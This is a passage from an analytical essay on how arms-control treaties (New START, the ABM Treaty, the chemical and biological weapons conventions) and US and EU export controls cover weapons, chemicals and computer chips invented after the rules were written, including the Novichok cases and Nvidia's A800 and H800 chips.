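| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Outside all three categories |

Avangard was new because it manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere for much of its flight instead of falling like an ordinary warhead. But Russia mounted it on the RS-18, an old missile on the treaty's list of existing ICBMs, and the counting rules applied to that missile and whatever re-entry vehicles it carried. Russia showed the system to American inspectors in November 2019 and put the first ones into service a month later. Nobody needed the new-kinds clause because Russia accepted that the system counted. A less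 cooperative government might have argued that a missile carrying a glider was no longer "ballistic", since most of the flight does not follow a ballistic path.

The clause existed for weapons like Poseidon and Burevestnik. Both are meant to carry nuclear warheads over intercontinental distances, as an ICBM does, but neither is a ballistic missile or a bomber. Russia maintained that they fell outside the treaty and that covering them would require an amendment, which it could refuse. By September 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had not yet questioned Russia about the systems that might fall outside the treaty's definitions. Some American analysts later wanted to refuse to extend the treaty unless Russia agreed to count them. Others preferred to extend it first and negotiate afterwards, because most of the weapons would not enter service until the late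 2020s. President Biden extended it for five years in 2021 without that condition.

The negotiations never took place. Russia called off a meeting of the commission planned for November 2022, amid the war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Putin announced successful tests of both Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

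*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

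### When one side wants the weapon

The ABM Treaty and New START both referred questions about new kinds of weapons to a joint commission, but they differed on what a country could do if the talks failed. Under either of the main readings of the ABM Treaty, it could not deploy a laser defence until the other side agreed. Under New START, it could deploy a Poseidon unless both sides agreed to limit the weapon. This default matters more than the duty to consult, because a government that is already free to deploy a weapon gains nothing by agreeing to limit it.

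Even so, talks under the ABM Treaty were slow. In January 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a working group on which activities the treaty permitted. Gorbachev suggested that experts list the devices that neither country could put into space, but the Federation of American Scientists reported that the group had achieved nothing and that Washington was still officially committed to the broad reading.

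A decade later, talks did produce a text, the agreements of 1997, though these never took effect. The treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles but not those against shorter-range ones, and improving technology had blurred the difference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the agreements drew a line at an interceptor speed of 3 kilometres per second. Slower systems would be free of the treaty's limits if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Each country would still decide for itself whether its faster systems, the ones more likely to threaten Russia's deterrent, complied.

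Consultation can still give the objecting side information and time, and a government that breaches the procedure gives its domestic critics a specific violation to object to. The Soviet Union got some leverage from the ABM dispute by refusing to conclude a treaty on offensive missiles until the dispute was resolved, but it dropped that condition in September 1989. Congress did more to restrain SDI than any joint commission, and it could do so because the ABM Treaty contained a ban that senators could defend. New START had no comparable ban covering Poseidon, so senators could not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty by developing it.

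A stronger default restriction on new technologies also gives a determined government more reason to leave a treaty. Either party could withdraw from the ABM Treaty with six months' notice, and from New START with three months' notice, if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. A company cannot withdraw from a national law, so a rule that forbids a new technology until a regulator agrees should be more durable in a statute than it was in a treaty.

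## How do the chemical and biological weapons treaties cover agents invented later?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, begins with a general ban and then allows exceptions. A new poison is therefore illegal as soon as a government makes it for use as a weapon. Nobody first has to show that it resembles an older agent, as they would under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, or wait for two governments to agree on limits, as they would under New START.

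### The general purpose criterion

The ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on Article II, which defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes", regardless of its origin or how it is made. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit the purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

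The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to purify drinking water, but an army that puts the same chlorine into shells has made chemical weapons. The condition on types and quantities is useful to inspectors because intentions are hard to prove. A laboratory might need a few grams of nerve agent to test antidotes, but a tonne would be inconsistent with that purpose.

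The purpose clause is very wide, since almost anything is toxic in a large enough dose. Congress copied the definition into the statute that the Supreme Court, in *Bond*, refused to apply to a private quarrel. But the definition does not mention plants, so herbicides like those American forces sprayed in Vietnam fall outside it unless they also harm people or animals.

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments declare and what inspectors check. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, Schedule 1 is for chemicals with mainly military uses, while the other two contain chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses. Some entries name one chemical, while others cover a family of close relatives that share a fixed molecular core but vary in other parts. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical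 weapons", according to the annex that contains them (reprinted in OPCW 2019).

The convention therefore uses a standard to decide what is forbidden and a rule to decide what inspectors routinely check. A gap in the schedules weakens inspection but does not make any weapon legal.

### Novichok agents and the schedules

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks during the Cold War. Books and articles had discussed them for years but gave conflicting chemical structures. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but could not verify any of the information, and the schedules stayed as they had been since 1997 (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

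On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but the same chemical killed a woman in nearby Amesbury that summer. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules at the time.

The attack was illegal even though the schedules did not list the agent, because a nerve agent is a toxic chemical and murder is not a permitted purpose. Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, denied the accusation by asserting that Russia had never had a programme called "novichok", according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*. He did not rely on the gap in the schedules. Governments' dispute after Salisbury was over who had carried out the attack, unlike their decades-long dispute over whether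 the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas.

The gap did weaken inspection. Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* notes that Schedule 1 chemicals are subject to particularly strict declaration and verification rules, and none of these applied to an unlisted agent. The OPCW also lacked reference data on such agents, and its advisers asked for some so that laboratories could identify them in later samples.

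Even so, a government with a full-scale novichok factory would have had to declare it. Article II's definition of a production facility includes plants making unlisted chemicals that can be used as weapons and have no permitted use above one tonne a year. Britain accused Russia of failing for many years to declare programmes dating from the 1970s. The absence of novichoks from the treaty's lists mattered more for small laboratories, which that part of the definition exempts.

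Correcting the list took more than two years. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals, each with four variable parts of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle estimates that such a description covers about 300 billion molecules, not counting ring-shaped variants. This is because two of the parts have 880 possible forms each, and the other two have 386,760 possible combinations between them.

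Russia objected that some of these might be fairly harmless, and that two families might still miss other agents. Its own proposal had five groups of chemicals, and its versions of the two Western families covered only seven molecules. The OPCW's Executive Council approved the Western proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian one in February, largely because one of the five groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the full conference of member states. Russia dropped the disputed group, and in November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect in June 2020. They were the annex's first update, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

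That August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with another novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. Its structure combined features of two of the new entries, but none of the entries covered it, even though they had taken effect only weeks earlier and described hundreds of billions of molecules. There is no public evidence that its makers chose it to stay off the list, and they would have gained little by doing so, because the general purpose criterion covered it anyway.

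Nobody has been able to enforce that prohibition against Russia. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other governments formally asked Russia for explanations. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address their questions. A member can also demand an inspection of a suspected site, but no member ever has, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*.

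Kelle wants governments to reaffirm that the criterion applies beyond wars between states, the negotiators' main concern in the 1980s. This is a sensible precaution, given how narrowly the Supreme Court read the American version in *Bond*.

### The law-enforcement exemption

The general purpose criterion is only as strict as its list of permitted purposes, and the most troublesome entry is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". This exemption lets police keep riot-control agents such as tear gas, which the convention defines as unscheduled chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects appear quickly and disappear soon after exposure ends. But the word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control, so a government can argue that its police may also use stronger chemicals.

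In October 2002, Russian special forces used a chemical agent that acts on the central nervous system against armed Chechen separatists who were holding about 900 hostages in a Moscow theatre. Crowley and Dando (2024), in *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, describe it as a secret weapon, probably made from derivatives of the anaesthetic fentanyl. It sedated the people inside, and the troops stormed the building and shot all the separatists. The chemical killed more than 120 of the hostages.

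The fentanyl derivatives were clearly toxic chemicals, because temporary incapacitation is enough to meet the definition. The treaty's wording supports arguments both for and against including them in the law enforcement exemption. Ending a siege is a normal police task, which favours Russia. But the type of chemical must also suit the purpose, and a gas that kills so many of the people it is meant to save is poorly suited to a rescue. As late as 2018, Russia maintained that the convention did not regulate the use of such aerosols in law enforcement.

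In December 2021 the OPCW's members voted 85 to 10 to close part of the gap. Their *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". They did this because an aerosol spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and police need it to work fast, so the margin between sedating people and killing them can be very small. The members based the decision on the science at the time and asked their advisers to keep reviewing it. A safer sedative could therefore reopen the question, much as a milder tear gas led Britain to change its reading of the Geneva Protocol in 1970.

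Russia, China, Iran and Syria rejected the decision as beyond the OPCW's powers and without legal effect. Crowley and Dando support it but point out that it does not define the chemicals it covers and applies only to aerosols, which excludes gases and darts. It also excludes chemicals that act on other systems of the body.

None of these limits appears in Article II, so a government could now argue that whatever the 2021 decision omits must be allowed, a risk familiar from the ABM Treaty. The preamble offers some protection because it stresses that the convention's prohibitions are comprehensive and not limited to listed chemicals.

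### Tear gas in Ukraine

The convention has a separate rule for riot-control agents in war. Under Article I, as reproduced by NTI, each member "undertakes not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but an army may not use it to attack enemy soldiers. This settled most of the old argument about whether tear gas was "similar" to poison gas. Some room for dispute remains because the convention does not define "method of warfare" and the United States still regards certain defensive uses as lawful.

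Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 of Russian forces using munitions that contained riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). In one case in September 2024, a drone dropped a grenade into a trench, and OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed that samples from the scene contained the tear gas CS. Reuters had earlier reported Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the gas to force soldiers into the open and then shoot them.

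Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the inquiry into the September incident as the first to link the gas to the Russian military. The laboratories established that CS was present, but the evidence linking it to Russia comes from Ukraine's own investigation and includes a video posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. The dispute is mainly about evidence, as it was after Salisbury.

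### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no schedules or inspectors, used similar wording two decades before the chemical treaty. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production", of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

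In 1972 biologists were only beginning to splice genes from one organism into another. Thirty years later, American researchers built infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using its published genetic sequence. A list of natural diseases might not have clearly covered a virus assembled in a laboratory, but Article I does. The treaty's members have confirmed this at their review conferences, held roughly every five years. In 2006 they declared that Article I covers natural, artificial and altered agents and their components. That includes the products of synthetic biology, which is the design and construction of organisms or their parts.

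The members have also used these declarations to address a gap in the treaty, which bans making and keeping biological weapons but does not expressly ban using them. They reaffirmed in 1996, in a passage that Meduza quotes, that any use without a peaceful purpose is "effectively a violation" of Article I.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the 1970s. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and altered bacteria to resist antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992, under Russian president Boris Yeltsin.

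The Soviet programme breached the treaty rather than evading it. Officials hid the programme and denied that it existed; they did not claim that an altered plague germ fell outside Article I. Better wording would not have stopped them. Inspections might have made the work harder to hide, although vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment.

The difference in enforcement became important in February 2026, two years after Navalny died in prison. In the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), the five governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and that poisoning was highly likely the cause of death. Russia dismissed the claims as "absurd insinuations" and argued that the OPCW could not consider epibatidine because it was outside the chemical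 convention, according to the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. Russia wanted toxins handled only under the biological treaty, whose formal remedy is a complaint to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

Russia's argument is weak because the chemical convention covers toxic chemicals regardless of origin, and Schedule 1 has included two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, from the start. The overlap between the treaties is useful because a substance on the border between chemistry and biology falls under both. But it also lets an accused government argue about which body should hear the case.

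### The United Nations definition of 1948

The oldest and most ambitious of the three attempts to cover future weapons of this kind dates from August 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to separate its work from that of the commission on atomic energy. The definition covered atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect".

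This is a similarity clause, but a better one than the 1899 phrase about balloons, because it identifies the property to compare. A new weapon must be about as destructive as those on the list, but it need not fly, spread through the air or work by a nuclear reaction. The wording leaves open how close the comparison must be, and the listed weapons vary enormously in how many people they can kill.

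The larger problem is that the 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction was written to divide work between two commissions, not to ban anything. Later treaties borrowed the term. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, forbids countries to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit but does not define the latter, so lawyers often use the 1948 definition. Starting in 1975, the Soviet Union proposed a general treaty against new weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies replied that nobody could define or verify a ban on unknown weapons, and that governments should negotiate about particular weapons as they appeared. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has had the subject on its agenda for decades without producing a treaty.

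## How do export controls reach goods that are on no list?

Whether the chemical weapons treaty prohibits a substance depends on what its owner intends to do with it. Export law applies the same idea to sales and requires the seller to do much of the assessment.

Most export control works from lists. In the United States, a firm may export without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one, according to *General Prohibitions* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the system. Suppose a manufacturer receives a foreign order for vacuum pumps. It checks the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by their technical characteristics, and finds that its pump is too weak to be listed. An unlisted product normally needs no licence.

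An end-use control adds a second step. If the manufacturer knows that the pump will help make a nuclear weapon, it needs a licence anyway. The manufacturer also needs a licence if BIS has told it that the sale is too risky, or if the buyer is on a government list of restricted customers.

### Iraq and the origin of the rules

Around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, American officials discovered that Iraq had been making chemical and biological weapons and missiles with what a Commerce Department speech, *"Catch All" Controls*, calls "low-level dual-use items". Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. Listing every such item would have required licences for much ordinary trade, just as Western governments were shortening their Cold War export control lists.

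President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990. The Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports*, written at the time, quotes a plan to require licenses for any goods "destined for a publicly listed company, ministry, project ..." engaged in worrying activities. The same group, which campaigns against the spread of weapons, complained in *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq* that the announcement also revealed approvals for supercomputers to Brazil and India. The Brazilian machine was for an aircraft company that had helped Iraq with missiles. Even a perfect catch-all only requires exporters to ask for permission, which a government may grant.

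The initiative could achieve little alone, because a buyer refused by an American firm could try a German one. When the regulations came out in 1991, Bush said that his administration was seeking allied support, according to the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). Germany tightened its law in 1990 and 1992 and sharply raised the penalties, according to *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* (2002) by Rietz, a lawyer who had defended German executives over exports to Iraq. The European Union adopted a common catch-all in 1994.

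In a history of nuclear trade controls, Ian Stewart argues that these reforms were too limited. Governments preferred voluntary and ad hoc measures to treaty rules because they cared more about getting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended indefinitely.

### What the American rules cover

Part 744 of the US Export Administration Regulations, reproduced in the eCFR's *Control Policy*, contains most of the end-use controls. The table shows some of the main ones. The arms-embargoed countries it refers to include China.

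| Forbidden use without a licence | Goods covered | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives and some other nuclear work | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Everywhere except a list of trusted countries |
| Missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 km | Anything | A list of countries of missile concern |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Anything | Worldwide |
| Making chips at a plant that produces advanced ones | Anything | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
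| Building or running a supercomputer | Chips, computers and parts in named categories | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
| Data centres renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms | Advanced AI chips and related items | Worldwide |

End-use controls apply to anything destined for a forbidden use, including goods that nobody has invented yet, so they need no similarity clause. But the forbidden uses are a list, and a use that nobody foresaw isn't covered until regulators add it. A novel product going into a nerve-agent plant has been covered since the early 1990s, while an ordinary chip going into a Chinese supercomputer was covered only when BIS added that use in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

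Coverage also varies with politics. The rule on military customers applies to all goods for Russia and Belarus, but for China it applies only to goods named in a supplement, because a wider rule would affect far more trade.

### How much an exporter must know

Most of these controls depend on the exporter's knowledge. BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, in the version in force in August 2026, defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. A sales manager therefore can't avoid the controls by telling staff not to ask what the pumps are for.

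Exporters have no general duty to investigate their customers. Under BIS guidance, they may accept what a customer says unless "red flags" appear, in which case they must check. One of the agency's standard examples of a red flag is a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers.

Some rules go further and require a licence when the exporter can't find out a key fact about how the goods will be used. A firm that knows its product will go into a rocket in one of the countries of missile concern needs a licence even if it can't find out the rocket's range. Similarly, BIS requires a licence for certain chip-making goods if the exporter can't tell whether the factory makes advanced chips.

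Exporters have long complained that they cannot tell how much suspicion counts as knowledge, when a wrong guess can bring criminal charges. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", which would have given exporters something close to a numerical threshold. It also offered a safe harbour to protect firms that followed set steps. But it added a "reasonable person" standard, which could have caught an honest firm that missed what a more careful one would have noticed. BIS kept the old definition of knowledge.

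The official reply is that exporters don't have to guess, because an exporter in doubt can hold the shipment, ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. This reply has some merit, and requiring knowledge also makes the rule fairer. But an exporter can lose a sale while waiting for an answer. The rule also burdens careful firms most, because a firm that asks its customers few questions will tend to see few red flags.

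### Letters and lists of buyers

The government can remove the doubt by telling a firm that it needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" notice. BIS may send one to a single company or publish it as an amendment to the regulations if it judges that there is an "unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use. A senior official can give the notice by telephone, but a signed letter must follow within two working days. The notice applies even if the exporter knew nothing about the risk, and BIS need not publish the intelligence behind its decision.

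Letters to individual companies are the fastest tool in the system. BIS used one in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China, weeks before it published general rules. In May 2025 it sent letters to the leading makers of chip-design software, requiring licences for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in early July during trade negotiations. An unannounced letter can reach a new product within days, but competitors who have not received one may keep selling, and a government can give up the restriction just as quickly in a negotiation.

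The Entity List restricts exports to named buyers. BIS may add a foreign company or institution if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Exporters then need a licence to supply it with whatever goods the entry specifies, which often means everything under US jurisdiction. Because the listing is tied to the buyer, it still applies if the buyer switches to a newer technology.

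The obvious way to evade the control is to buy under another name. In 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American parts in supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons work. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, kept supplying the university through an alias until 2021, and some of its employees in China knew who the customer was. The company pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million. The case shows that prosecutors can prove knowledge when staff leave evidence in emails, although doing so took years.

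A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign firm at least half owned by listed companies, which would have spared officials from naming each new subsidiary. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later, in November, after a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

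Under a catch-all, officials decide whether to allow a sale, so suppliers can still get licences to sell to listed companies. BIS approved most of the applications to supply two listed Chinese companies, the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, during a period of about five months covered by figures that a congressional committee released in 2021. It granted 113 licences worth $61 billion to Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion to SMIC's. Those values are for approved sales rather than actual shipments, and many of the licences were for less advanced products.

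### The temporary category for new inventions

In 2012 BIS created a holding category, 0Y521, for goods it had not foreseen but thought important enough to control. In each entry's code, a letter replaces the Y to show whether the item is equipment, materials, software or something else. BIS can add an item quickly, and exporters then need a licence to send it to nearly every country except Canada. The entry expires after a year unless BIS renews it. That year is supposed to give the United States time to persuade other governments to control the item too.

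BIS has used the category only a few times. Its entries have included biological sensors, folding wings for aircraft, and an epoxy coating that hides electronics from X-ray inspection. The folding-wing entry worked as intended, since technology for such wings later went onto the list that the United States shares with its allies.

In January 2020 BIS used 0Y521 to control software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite images. The entry covered only software that had a graphical interface for picking out sample objects, adjusted the samples for scale, colour and rotation, and trained a "deep convolutional neural network", the usual design for image recognition at the time. A product that used another type of network, or took its samples without a graphical interface, was not covered. So 0Y521 is more a way to add new rules quickly than a catch-all, and those rules may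 be as easy to design around as any older entry.

### The European version

The European Union's dual-use regulation (2021) requires exporters to get licences from national authorities for listed goods. Article 4 extends this requirement to unlisted goods intended for weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military equipment that was itself exported illegally.

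European and American law differ mainly in what an exporter must do when it learns of a forbidden use. An American firm must get a licence, while a European firm must tell its national authority, which decides whether the sale needs one. The European rule partly addresses the complaint about uncertainty, because the firm reports the facts and an official draws the legal conclusion.

The drawback is that national authorities can reach different conclusions about similar sales, and the regulation lets each state require a licence when an exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. Germany once gave its exporters more certainty with a short list of suspect countries, but the EU regulation of 2009 superseded such national lists, as Hibbs (2017) explains. A country list is easy to follow, but it misses goods that the buyer routes through an unlisted country.

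Article 5, new in 2021, covers unlisted surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The European Commission and Parliament first wanted a much wider clause. *EU Dual-Use Reform*, a paper by Germany's main industry federation, the BDI, objected that this clause would apply to any information technology that might threaten human rights, whereas catch-alls were meant to stop weapons of mass destruction. The final text covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. EU guidance from 2024 lists facial and emotion recognition, location tracking and video surveillance as possible examples.

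SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that governments had earlier avoided controlling tools with real civilian uses because they feared disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. SIPRI thinks a catch-all could help, since officials can stop a sale to a secret police force without requiring a licence for every sale to a bank. It is less clear whether officials will use it, because the phrase "specially designed" gives a manufacturer of general-purpose software an easy argument that Article 5 does not apply.

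### Do the controls stop anything?

Nobody can measure how many weapons projects these rules have prevented. Licence statistics are a poor guide because a seller who does not suspect a forbidden use never applies for a licence. The evidence from audits and captured weapons is more informative, but not very encouraging.

In January 2004 Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, reported that a New Zealander had legally bought unlisted American parts for a homemade cruise missile. BIS widened the missile rule that November. The current rule would still not stop such a sale, because outside the countries of concern it covers only missiles meant to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The auditors also found that officials had made follow-up visits for about 1% of 2,490 missile-related licences.

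In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and communications systems recovered in Ukraine. They contained at least 450 kinds of foreign components, mostly from American companies, and only about 80 kinds were subject to specific US export controls. Some had probably been bought years before the invasion. But parts kept arriving afterwards through traders in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, even though the rule covered all goods for Russia's military. A chipmaker that sells through a chain of distributors may not know that its chips will end up in a missile. Western governments responded by publishing a list of about fifty customs codes for the parts Russia most wanted, so that exporters would know which orders to examine.

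### Renting instead of buying

The newest American control deals with a use that the older ones missed. By 2025 the rules restricted chips for supercomputers in China and advanced chips for Chinese-owned data centres abroad. But a Malaysian company could still buy such chips and rent them over the internet to a Chinese AI developer, which would get the computing power without importing anything.

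BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips they know will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule has been in force since 19 November. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Data centres already serving such firms have 90 days to get a licence.

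The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. This matters because a control based only on what the seller knew on the day of export is easy to satisfy, even if the customer later changes plans.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip released in 2022. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so splitting a large training run between neighbouring buildings would not avoid the rule. A Chinese firm could apparently still rent several smaller, unconnected clusters, which would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for running many copies of a finished one.

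## What happened when export controls defined computers and chips by performance?

The new rule on rented computing power applies only to advanced chips, which BIS identifies by calculating their performance. American officials have controlled fast computers in much the same way since at least the early 1990s. A manufacturer can calculate a machine's performance score without knowing who will buy it, which avoids arguments about what an exporter knew. But a designer can also calculate the score in advance and aim just below the limit.

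### Supercomputers and MTOPS

In the 1990s the US government feared that other countries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It required licences to export computers above a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated the figure from a computer's specifications, without having to run it. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, warned that the result was "not the actual performance of a given machine for a given application".

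As computers got faster, the limit soon became outdated. A 1996 revision raised the general threshold from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers, according to GAO. Three years later, Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple promoted this with a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the machine.

President Clinton raised the limit for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia to 6,500 in 1999, then in further steps to 85,000 by January 2001. A year later President Bush raised it to 190,000, a change that GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined. The limit had grown 95-fold in six years, far faster than single processors had improved, partly because manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine. The Bush administration expected computers with 32 Intel processors to become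 widely available in early 2002, as IT World Canada's *GAO* reported, and argued that foreign firms would supply them if American firms could not.

A buyer could also avoid the limit by connecting many ordinary computers into a cluster. A hundred desktop machines rated at 1,900 MTOPS each have a nominal total of 190,000 MTOPS, and none of them would have needed a licence even under the 1996 limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" because the controls applied to individual machines and officials could not stop a country from linking unlicensed ones.

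The Bush administration cited clusters as a reason to raise the threshold, since there was little point in refusing to sell a machine that the buyer could imitate with ordinary computers. The auditors replied that the increases "were not adequately justified". Both had a point. A cluster works well on a problem that divides into independent parts, but much less well when the parts must keep exchanging results, because the connections between ordinary computers are slow. Large single machines were therefore still worth controlling for some military work, but regulators could not identify that work from a machine's MTOPS rating.

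In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops. The formula multiplies each processor's speed on 64-bit numbers by 0.9 if the processor is built to work on whole rows of numbers at once and by 0.3 if it isn't, then adds up the results. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, and BIS has had to raise it repeatedly.

The precision of 64-bit arithmetic suits simulations of nuclear explosions. But developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chipmaker could make a chip much better at AI without changing its score much.

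### The 2022 test and the A800

In October 2022 BIS introduced a separate test for AI chips. A chip was controlled only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Multiplying by the number of bits lets officials compare chips that work at different levels of precision. BIS included the condition on link speed because developers train large models by dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. The old clusters were weak at passing results between chips, and BIS hoped to exploit that weakness.

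Nvidia's A100, then widely used for AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score was 16 × 312 = 4,992, and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS therefore appears to have designed the test around this chip.

Within weeks Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It then did the same to its newer H100 to make the H800. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but the control did not cover it because its link was too slow to meet the second condition.

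The A800 and H800 are clear examples of evasion in the sense used here, which does not imply illegality. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's clear test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. A government that publishes exact limits can hardly complain when firms sell what those limits allow. But the slower link was only a modest handicap, since engineers can reorganise training so that the chips communicate less often. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

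### Performance density and the H20

BIS rewrote the test in October 2023. It dropped the condition on link speed, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as the parameter around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. BIS replaced it with two formulas:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's die in square millimetres

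MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and BIS counts only the area made with modern three-dimensional transistors.

Export Compliance Daily gives the bands that BIS adopted. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, they amount to three tests, and meeting any one of them brings a chip under control:

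- TPP of at least 4,800
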